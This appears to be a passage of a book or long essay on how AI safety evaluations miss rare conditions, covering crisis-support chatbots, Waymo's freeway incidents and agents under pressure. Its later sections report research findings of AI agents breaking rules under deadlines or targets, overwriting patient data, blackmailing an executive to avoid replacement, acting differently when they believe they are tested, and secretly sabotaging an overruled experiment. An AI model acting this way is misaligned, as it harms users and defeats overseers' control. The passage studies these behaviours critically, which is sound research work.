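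If she waits until she has ten times as many ratings, she will have about 9,500 good ones and 50 bad ones. Her estimate will still be 0.5%, but its margin of error will be much narrower, so she will be more certain of a number that is wrong by a factor of ten. To discover the error, she needs information from outside the ratings, such as a reviewer's reading of randomly chosen conversations that nobody rated.

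Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described a related difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A judge decides whether a defendant should await trial in jail or at home. Only a released defendant can fail to appear in court, so the records don't show whether detained defendants would have appeared if released. An analyst can't simply assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the files.

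The same thing happens when software selects conversations for human review and staff label the ones it flags. If the software doesn't recognise the slang some teenagers use to talk about self-harm, staff never see those conversations, and software retrained on their labels won't learn the slang either. Adding a small random sample of unflagged conversations to the review would begin to fix this, whereas flagging ten times as many by the same rule would not.

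A similar problem arises in test-driving. Kalra and Paddock describe trained operators who sit behind the wheel and take control when a failure seems close. The operators are right to intervene, but doing so prevents the outcome that the developer wanted to count. Engineers then estimate whether the car would have crashed, so part of the safety record consists of estimates.

### Why reweighting needs some data to start from

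A developer who knows that her data has the wrong mix of conditions can correct for it by weighting each conversation. The weight is the condition's share of real use divided by its share of the data, so conversations from under-represented conditions count for more. The same method works when she has oversampled rare cases on purpose.

If a condition is absent from the data, reweighting can't estimate its failure rate, because there are no conversations to weight. The developer can either guess the rate or leave the condition out, which amounts to assuming that it has the same failure rate as the rest.

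With very little data, the method gives a poor estimate. Suppose the developer's 10,000 conversations include only 2 crisis conversations, when real use would have produced 20. Each then gets a weight of 10. If the true failure rate in crises is 5%, there is a 90% chance that both conversations go well, and the method then estimates that crises add nothing to the overall failure rate. If one fails, the method estimates that crises cause 10 failures per 10,000 conversations, when the true figure is 1. The estimates would be correct on average over many such samples, but no single sample can give one close to the true figure.

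Reweighting also treats the cases in the data as typical of their condition. If the only two users in crisis both wrote clear messages at midday, giving each ten times the weight counts them as twenty such users, and the data still include no one writing at 3 a.m. after two nights without sleep.

### How well behaviour carries over to untested conditions

A model sometimes behaves much the same in a condition for which the developer has no data as it does elsewhere. The available tests show that assuming this can be badly wrong, though several of them are too small or too uneven to show by how much.

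Training pushes a language model towards texts unlike those from which its reward model learned. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. At first both the smaller and the large models' scores rose. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell, because the language model was producing answers that the smaller model scored too highly.

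For *reWordBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues made small changes to the wording of test inputs that should not affect which of two answers is better. Leading reward models became much less accurate, sometimes worse than chance. Neither experiment involved anybody in crisis, but both make it risky to assume that a reward model that is accurate on ordinary prompts will also be accurate on a panicked message full of typing errors.

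A change of language is a larger shift. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Someone who tested only in English would have expected it to refuse about 90% in the other languages too.

The size of this drop is uncertain, partly because the requests differed in more than language. The English requests were blunt, while the others had a cultural frame, such as a royal court or a collection of folklore. Faruna considers language the main cause, but the headline comparison can't separate its effect from that of the framing. The software that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a longer refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. With only 14 requests per language, the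 ranking of the four languages could also be due to chance.

Faruna documented one harmful reply in each of the four languages, including an explanation in Igala of how to prepare substances that can sedate or kill. The model gave no such help in response to the English requests. The failures are therefore real, even though 35% is not a reliable estimate of the refusal rate for Igala speakers.

In a disaster, a model can face a change of language when the stakes are high. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four openly available models on translating COVID-19 information between English and 30 other languages. It scored each translation by its overlap with a human one and treated scores below 20 as a substantial loss of information. Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model from Meta, scored 38 from English into Brazilian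 Portuguese and 0.03 into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia. None of the four models reached 17 in Tigrinya. Translation into English was generally better than translation out of it, so relief workers could use such models more safely to read messages from affected people than to send instructions to them.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also wrote 100 disaster scenarios with the help of ChatGPT, translated them by machine, and asked Llama 3.2 how urgent each one was. It rated a major gas leak in a residential area "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic.

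Some of this variation comes from the translations. The Chinese version describes a leak of "atmosphere" rather than gas, which a sensible reader might also find less alarming. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, so the result doesn't show how the largest models would do. The study's eight human annotators read Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi besides English, and none judged the Amharic or Marathi versions. However, the source of the error matters little to a relief agency that runs this small model on machine-translated messages. Testing the model in English would not have alerted the agency to problems with messages in Amharic.

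### Waymo's average and the freeway closures

Driverless taxis are a public example of a system with a good average record that has trouble in a particular condition. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (roughly 180 instead of about 1,020). In a September post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal".

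The average is good evidence for what it measures, and it doesn't depend on Waymo's analysis alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. However, IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, which the company supplies voluntarily.

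The averages combine very different results. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, but front-to-rear collisions were only 48% lower. The police-reportable crashes that IIHS counted were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that figure is weak evidence of a problem. In Waymo's newer data, which covers 21 million miles in Austin, injury crashes were 84% below the benchmark. The two analyses count different crashes, so they don't prove that the cars improved, but the later result is a good reason not to give the earlier one much weight.

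Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

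This would have been hard to foresee from the 82% figure, which counts crashes with injuries. Waymo says that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Waymo reweights it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but that doesn't add freeway driving to the comparison. The freeway service was also new and limited. Waymo first offered it to passengers in California in November 2025, and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that it was available in five of the company's 13 operating areas.

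The closures do not refute the 82% or show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers. Comparing the two would require a failure rate for each, and therefore a count of all the closures each encountered, including those handled correctly. The strongest evidence against Waymo is that the company made corrections after May and its cars still kept entering construction zones.

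California's response treated freeways separately from city streets. Waymo's cars may still drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, but the freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Another hundred million miles on city streets would not show that. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but they can step in before a car enters a closure, so engineers will again have to judge what the car would have done otherwise.

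Past miles are also imperfect evidence about current cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. An average over the 271 million miles therefore combines different software versions as well as different roads, and the version carrying passengers today may have driven few of those miles.

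## Users in crisis and long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. People in distress can talk to a chatbot for months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 16-year-old in California whose months of conversation with ChatGPT included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. Tests of how chatbots respond to people in distress have mostly lasted one to five exchanges.

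### OpenAI's estimates and repairs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, assuming 800 million weekly users, as in the earlier figure of 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania. Software does the counting, and if it wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 of the other users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. It may also miss people who never state their intent outright.

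OpenAI had just updated GPT-5 and begun passing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, automatic graders scored the updated model as 91% compliant with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% for the August version. For long conversations, the company built a separate test from real-world scenarios in which failure was likely, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. Morrin describes a graph from the same announcement in which the August version gave fewer good replies as a conversation went on over 40 turns, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

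The two tests contain different conversations, so the scores of 95% and 91% do not show that ChatGPT is safer in long conversations than in short ones. What counts as "compliant" is also open to dispute. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to users in distress, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

The next fix addressed signs of risk that build up over time, including across several chats. A user might write on Monday that she sees no reason to go on, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask for help finding a home for her dog. The second request looks ordinary on its own. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk and that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 39% in tests that ran across several chats and by 50% in tests of long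 single conversations.

OpenAI reported these improvements without giving the rates before and after. If the 39% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 30% to 42%, or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously in a later, harmless chat.

### How a long conversation can erode a trained behaviour

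Training fixes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay the same throughout a conversation. The word "degrade" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that training wears off. The input does get longer, since for each new reply the model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A behaviour that training established for short inputs then has to hold for a very long one.

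There is good evidence that models can behave worse as conversations get longer. Besides OpenAI's graph, Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in one. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that, in long interactions repeated with 50 random seeds, a safe first reply did not reliably predict how the model behaved later.

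The reasons are less certain. One possible reason is "context rot", a general drop in performance as the input grows. If it affects safeguards, a mention of suicide in the third message would have less influence on the two-hundredth reply than it should. Another is precedent. A language model continues the text in front of it, and after thirty replies agreeing that a user's family is plotting against him, a thirty-first fits the pattern better than an objection. Morrin points to research in which chatbots usually began to talk of a relationship with the user after the second turn, and this talk then snowballed, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. A user whose suspicions have met with agreement all evening will also probably write with more conviction, and the model then responds to that conviction.

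In *DistressBench*, the crisis-support benchmark introduced earlier, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single exchanges. To find out whether replies got worse as a conversation went on, the Scale AI researchers who built it asked clinicians to label each turn. The clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance (0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the researchers withdrew the measure. The gap of about six points could come from worsening replies, but it could equally come from harder conversations or stricter marking.

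### The same distress, all at once or a little at a time

People reveal their troubles bit by bit in long conversations, so the effect of length is easy to confuse with the effect of gradual disclosure. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) separated the two in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as how to reply to a friend or what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five in the last message, while the other put one in every fifth message, sometimes as slight as an apology for being slow after sleeping badly.

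Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each of nine scenarios, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the danger. They hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out. The models' last replies met the standard in these shares of conversations:

| Model | Five signs in the last message | One sign in every fifth message |
|---|---|---|
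| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions had 21 turns, so length cannot explain the difference. GPT-5.5 would have looked mediocre in a test where the user states their distress in one message, but it almost never met the standard when the user revealed it gradually.

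GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, so the 3% is less bad than it sounds. But the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 failed more clearly, ignoring the distress altogether in 57% of the spread-out conversations, compared with 1% of the others.

The grading may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Peart and colleagues graded only the reply at turn 21, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 got no credit unless it repeated the advice. They also tested the models through the API, the interface for software developers, with reasoning switched off and without an app's extra layers, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has become better at connecting scattered signs.

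Peart and colleagues suspect that safeguards focus on acute crisis because mental health services do. A developer can write and test a rule for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, but it is much harder to write one for five passing remarks. They also note that Anthropic's guidelines call for Claude to volunteer information a user would want, while OpenAI's forbid its models to override what the user has requested. They did not test either explanation, and both Claude models also did worse when the signs were spread out.

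### What tests of single replies leave out

Morrin objects more broadly to judging a chatbot by one reply, even the last one in a long conversation. He compares this to running alcohol programmes only for people who are visibly jaundiced. Examiners assess trainee doctors over a whole interview with an actor, usually dozens of turns long. Morrin similarly wants chatbot tests to record when agreement with a delusion first appears, how it builds, and whether an early warning persists. Even a complete transcript has limits, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. So he also proposes asking participants afterwards how certain they feel and whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and finding out how they slept.

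Tests with longer conversations tend to support his concern, though some are weak evidence. Mpathic, a company that uses psychologists to test chatbots in long conversations, found that the quality of advice tends to fall as a conversation goes on and that almost all models struggled with subtle signs of risk. The company also earns money by advising the leading labs on such conversations, as Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports, so it benefits if they take the problem seriously.

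For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers posed as a user of companion chatbots. The chatbots at first discouraged stopping medication abruptly, but two characters eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision, and one encouraged the user to disregard a doctor. Because there was only one test user, the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

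### Obvious crises and ambiguous requests

The largest independent test so far gives a more favourable picture of recent models. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Another language model typically plays the user in such simulations. Transluce wrote 157 of these users, many of them deliberately difficult, and had them talk to 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automatic judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

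Simulated users are often too articulate or too agreeable, so Transluce checked its own against real use. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real people. This is a sensible way to learn from records that outsiders cannot read, but the patterns omit any distress that the companies' scans overlooked.

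Newer models handle obvious crises much better than older ones. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human help much more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because so many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating real use.

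Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote stories about suicide when the details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped draft farewell notes. Axios quoted Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann: "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." Helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occurred in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the text anyway, and a test that checks only for a mention of a crisis line would pass that reply.

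Requests for writing about suicide are hard to handle well. Some come from novelists, and a chatbot that refused every such request would fail many people who are in no danger. Refusing someone who is in danger may also do harm. Morrin notes that people often improve during supported contact with a crisis line and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt this improvement. Nobody has shown that an abrupt refusal by a chatbot has the same effect, but a developer can't assume that refusing is safe.

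OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the API. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. That makes API results such as those of Peart and colleagues harder to dismiss. However, the comparison does not cover the older models, which the companies had already removed from their apps. GPT-4o's poor scores come from the API, where it is still available, and the model may have behaved differently in ChatGPT.

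Transluce's data had more than a million messages in more than 50,000 conversations, an average of only about 20 messages each, roughly ten of them from the user. The results are strong evidence about crises that become visible within about ten exchanges, but weaker evidence about users who have been talking to the same chatbot for weeks.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

A model can say nothing harmful and still give a person in crisis too little help. *DistressBench* measures this shortfall. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and for each conversation they listed what a good reply should do, weighted by importance. If naming a crisis line is worth 20 points, acknowledging the person's pain 15 and avoiding blame 5, a reply that does only the last two scores 50%.

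The median of the 25 models scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. Replies prepared by the clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria while they worked and the models could not. The clinicians' score shows that a single reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but a counsellor answering without seeing them would probably score lower.

Models did best at avoiding harmful content. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for this, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Several models were consistently compassionate but did little to de-escalate. Common Sense Media (2025) warned about this combination in its assessment of chatbots for teenagers, because an empathetic tone can feel helpful while it delays real intervention.

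In 35.3% of the benchmark conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. Even the strongest model did so in 15.9% of such conversations. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations at random and found that 94.5% offered the suicidal user some route to human help, while 5.5% offered none at any point. Most of the omissions were cases of incomplete or generic advice, such as a crisis line without the particular safety step that the situation called for.

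One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations where the user's agitation was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. An ordinary refusal test, which checks only whether the model refused, would have counted these failures as passes.

*DistressBench* mostly tests short conversations. Of its 419 multi-turn conversations, 416 have exactly three user messages. A separate annex contains 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small Google model fail. Eighteen of these conversations had at least one violation, most often flattery, emotional dependency or agreement with psychotic beliefs. They are useful examples of what can go wrong in long conversations, but they don't measure how often ordinary ones fail.

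### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

People wrote or simulated all of these test conversations, often making them hard on purpose. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked at real conversations and found far fewer failures. They audited Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, using a random sample of 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025.

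Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model should respond to signs of risk by itself, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources. For the audit, a language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The remaining three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and two of those users received resources in other sessions.

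Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a much better record than the test sets had suggested. On one published set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash produced potentially harmful content in 6.2% of cases, compared with 18–52% for six general-purpose models. For these tests, Stamatis and colleagues ran Ash's model without its classifier, banners or extra monitoring, and the other models without their products' safeguards. Ash's users have those protections, so the tests probably understate how safe the product is.

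But the two results do not count the same thing. Every prompt in the test invited a harmful answer, while the great majority of the 20,000 conversations involved no risk. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, 3 were failures, or about 4%. The audit also counted a case as handled if crisis resources appeared, so a reply like those Transluce found, with a crisis line followed by the harmful text, would not have counted as a failure.

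The language model that searched the conversations could have missed cases, so clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing its results. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and all six users had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that missed cases make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations, at 95% confidence. But only 1% of the 600 involved such risk, so missed cases amounting to 0.5% of all conversations could be half of the conversations that involve it. Six successes in six such conversations rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

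Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has an obvious interest in the result. In their favour, they reported the three failures in detail and kept the reviewers of the 600 conversations blind to the software's verdicts. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and people who trust a product enough to do that may be less distressed, or more open about their distress, than others. Ash's users also come to talk about their mental health, so the audit is weak evidence about how a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT would treat someone who mentions a sleepless week while asking for help with an essay.

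Real conversations contained things a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One of Ash's users had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, and had explained it to the conversational model. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. A longer history can therefore make a model safer, although it can also do harm.

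### Training on simulated crises

If crises are scarce in the data, a developer can try adding simulated ones to the training. *DistressBench* gives some reason to expect this to work. When models were shown a reply that met a criterion they had missed, they could usually identify it if told the criterion, but otherwise preferred their own reply. Those cases accounted for 85% of the points the models had lost. So the models often seem able to produce the missing behaviour but don't favour it, and training can change what a model favours.

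In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct first psychiatric interviews, in which a clinician takes the patient's history and decides how urgently they need care. Software generated and played the patients, who revealed important facts only if the model built trust and asked the right questions. A second program graded each interview against a clinical checklist, and the grades were used as rewards for reinforcement learning.

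The researchers then tested the model on 256 new presentations designed to make it fail. Some patients hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, and others invented symptoms or pressed for an unsuitable drug. The main measure was under-triage, meaning failure to direct a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent or emergency care. The untrained model under-triaged 78 presentations (30.5%) and the trained model 33 (12.9%). The trained model also missed fewer warning signs of acute harm, 6.2% compared with 10.9%.

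Ratings by human experts make it unlikely that the trained model reduced under-triage only by sending everybody to hospital. In a separate trial, 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 others graded the interviews without knowing which model had conducted them. They gave the trained model the higher score in 46 of 60 pairs and also rated its care plans as more appropriate.

The same trial suggests that simulation may overstate the gains from training. Training raised the score from an automatic grader by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 when software played the patients, but by only 0.21 when psychiatrists played them and the same grader scored the interviews. The trained model's median interview took 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists. Across scenarios, the gain with simulated patients barely predicted the gain with psychiatrists. The under-triage rates come only from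 simulated patients, so the benefit for people could well be smaller than the drop from 30.5% to 12.9%.

In the 33 cases that remained, the patient had typically hidden the danger in a seemingly routine medical story. The trained model also left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of ordinary simulated interviews, down from 96.9%. That measure is strict, since a single omission from a long checklist counts, and most of the omissions had nothing to do with immediate danger. But Schmidgall and colleagues point out that omissions are hard to guard against from outside the model. A filter can block an unsafe prescription because the words are in the reply, but it has nothing to block when the model fails to ask the question that would have uncovered a hidden crisis.

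## Deadlines, high stakes and persistent attackers

A model's work can put it under pressure even when it isn't talking to anyone in distress. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares while a simulated manager pressed it for better results. The model made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Researchers run the same task with and without the pressure to find out how much of such behaviour the pressure causes.

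### The same task with and without pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a task and two tools that could each complete it. Suppose the task is to retrieve logs. The rules allow the first tool and forbid the second, which bypasses the access controls, and they state the harm the second tool would do. The permitted tool then returns an error every time. The model learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, so correcting its own request won't help. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

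The test ends there unless pressure is applied, in which case the model then receives up to twelve messages, each more urgent than the last. In the series about time, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away, and the messages start as automatic notices and end up coming from the company's top executives. Five other series deal with financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to the model's own position, offers of more power, and weaker monitoring. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

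The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each combined with all six kinds of pressure. The scenarios cover hacking, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves. The tools that appear dangerous are harmless stand-ins. For some of the 12 tested models, the table gives the share of tasks in which the model used the forbidden tool.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
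| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% |

Every model did worse under pressure, but the table probably overstates the effect. The calm test lasts one round and the pressure test up to thirteen, so a model under pressure also has more chances to fail. If the pressure messages had no effect and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same 3.7% risk in every round, it would have used the forbidden tool in at most 39% of tasks. The observed rate was 77.8%, which extra chances alone can't explain. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives at most 47%, which is about what Sehwag and colleagues observed. But more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came directly after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect. Thirteen rounds with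 neutral reminders would have been a better comparison.

Asking the models about the rules would not have revealed the problem. In more than 99% of cases they answered that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool. Their restraint also depended partly on the tool's name. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, o4-mini's rate of using it under pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

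### Targets that no permitted action can meet

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes threatening prompts from pressure that arises within the task itself, which a performance target can create. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested this kind of pressure on eight models, which made decisions over 30 simulated periods and could remember earlier ones. In one version the target rose every ten periods until no lawful decision could meet it, and in the other it stayed the same. The comparison is cleaner than PropensityBench's because both versions lasted equally long.

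No model broke the rules in either of the two main settings when the target was fixed. In the first setting, the models managed investments under a limit on how much they could put into one asset. All eight respected the limit for the first ten periods. After the target rose, seven broke it in 90–100% of their decisions over the next ten periods, while Gemini 2.5 Flash broke it in 20%.

In the second setting the models set wages, and the final target implied paying 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in the last ten periods, at rates from 46.7% to 100%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. GPT-5.4 had broken the investment limit in every decision once the target rose, so its good record on wages would have been a poor guide to how it handled investments.

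Ling and colleagues also compared the effects of return targets and explicit requests to break a rule, using separate single decisions. When a user asked for an investment above the limit, all eight models refused every time. When the models were given only a return target, with no request for a violation, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases. A red team that tested only forbidden requests would have found no violations by those two models.

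In a smaller experiment, *EAIR* (2026) tried to compare mild and strong pressure on teams of AI agents that compensated customers under a shared cap of $40 a quarter. Each of ten models had three runs at each level of pressure. Teams exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, through payments that each agent was individually allowed to make. The difference of five runs could easily be chance, and the stronger version changed the wording, the consequences and the manager's warnings at once. The high rate under mild pressure is more useful because it suggests that the teams had trouble keeping track of a shared limit however hard the manager pushed.

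*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) varied how a target was worded. In one of its 40 scenarios, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as data entry errors and overwrote them.

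Each scenario had one version that ordered the model to reach the target and another that only described the benefits of reaching it. Across both versions, the 12 models' rates of serious misconduct ranged from 0% to 62.8%. The order raised the rate of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, from 27.5% to 45.0%. GPT-5.5's rate was lower with the order, at 17.5% compared with 25.0%, but the difference was only three runs. Both versions put some pressure on the model, so neither gives a calm baseline.

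Claude Opus 4.7 showed no serious misconduct in 80 runs. Because the runs covered only 40 different scenarios, Li and colleagues calculate that the failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiment with high stakes is the study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email agent at an invented company. The agent had instructions to serve American interests. The company emails it read showed that a new executive, Kyle, planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The agent could send emails without approval.

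Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick did not do so with this prompt. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The affair was still in the emails, so the opportunity alone was not enough to prompt blackmail. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

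In a further 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. The model classified the situation as real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It classified the situation as a test in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. If the model's written reasoning reflects what it believed, this gap suggests that evaluation awareness made a large difference. But the runs were not randomly assigned to "real" and "test", so something that made the model take the threat more seriously in some runs might have led it both to classify the situation as real and to blackmail Kyle.

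Critics object that such scenarios are contrived, and Anthropic largely agrees. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes a researcher who describes adding one detail after another, such as an unreachable chief executive, until models saw harm as their only option. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the study's caveat that its prompts placed many important facts right next to each other. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study.

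One reply is that real use can be just as strange. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations*, an essay on an AI safety forum, points to instructions full of capital letters and threats, broken software that traps a model in a loop, and agents with far more access than they need. In at least one real incident, a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a change proposed by an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider, according to Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

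The critics are right that the 96% figure doesn't measure how often agents blackmail people at work. The comparison with the control runs is more robust, because the scenario was equally artificial in both. It shows that a threat or a conflict over goals can lead a model to exploit private information it would otherwise leave alone.

Models have changed since 2025, and Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They therefore looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent at an AI company objected to an experiment, and its manager overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made a hidden change in one run, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs combined. Most of the models sometimes interfered openly, ranging from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7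 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

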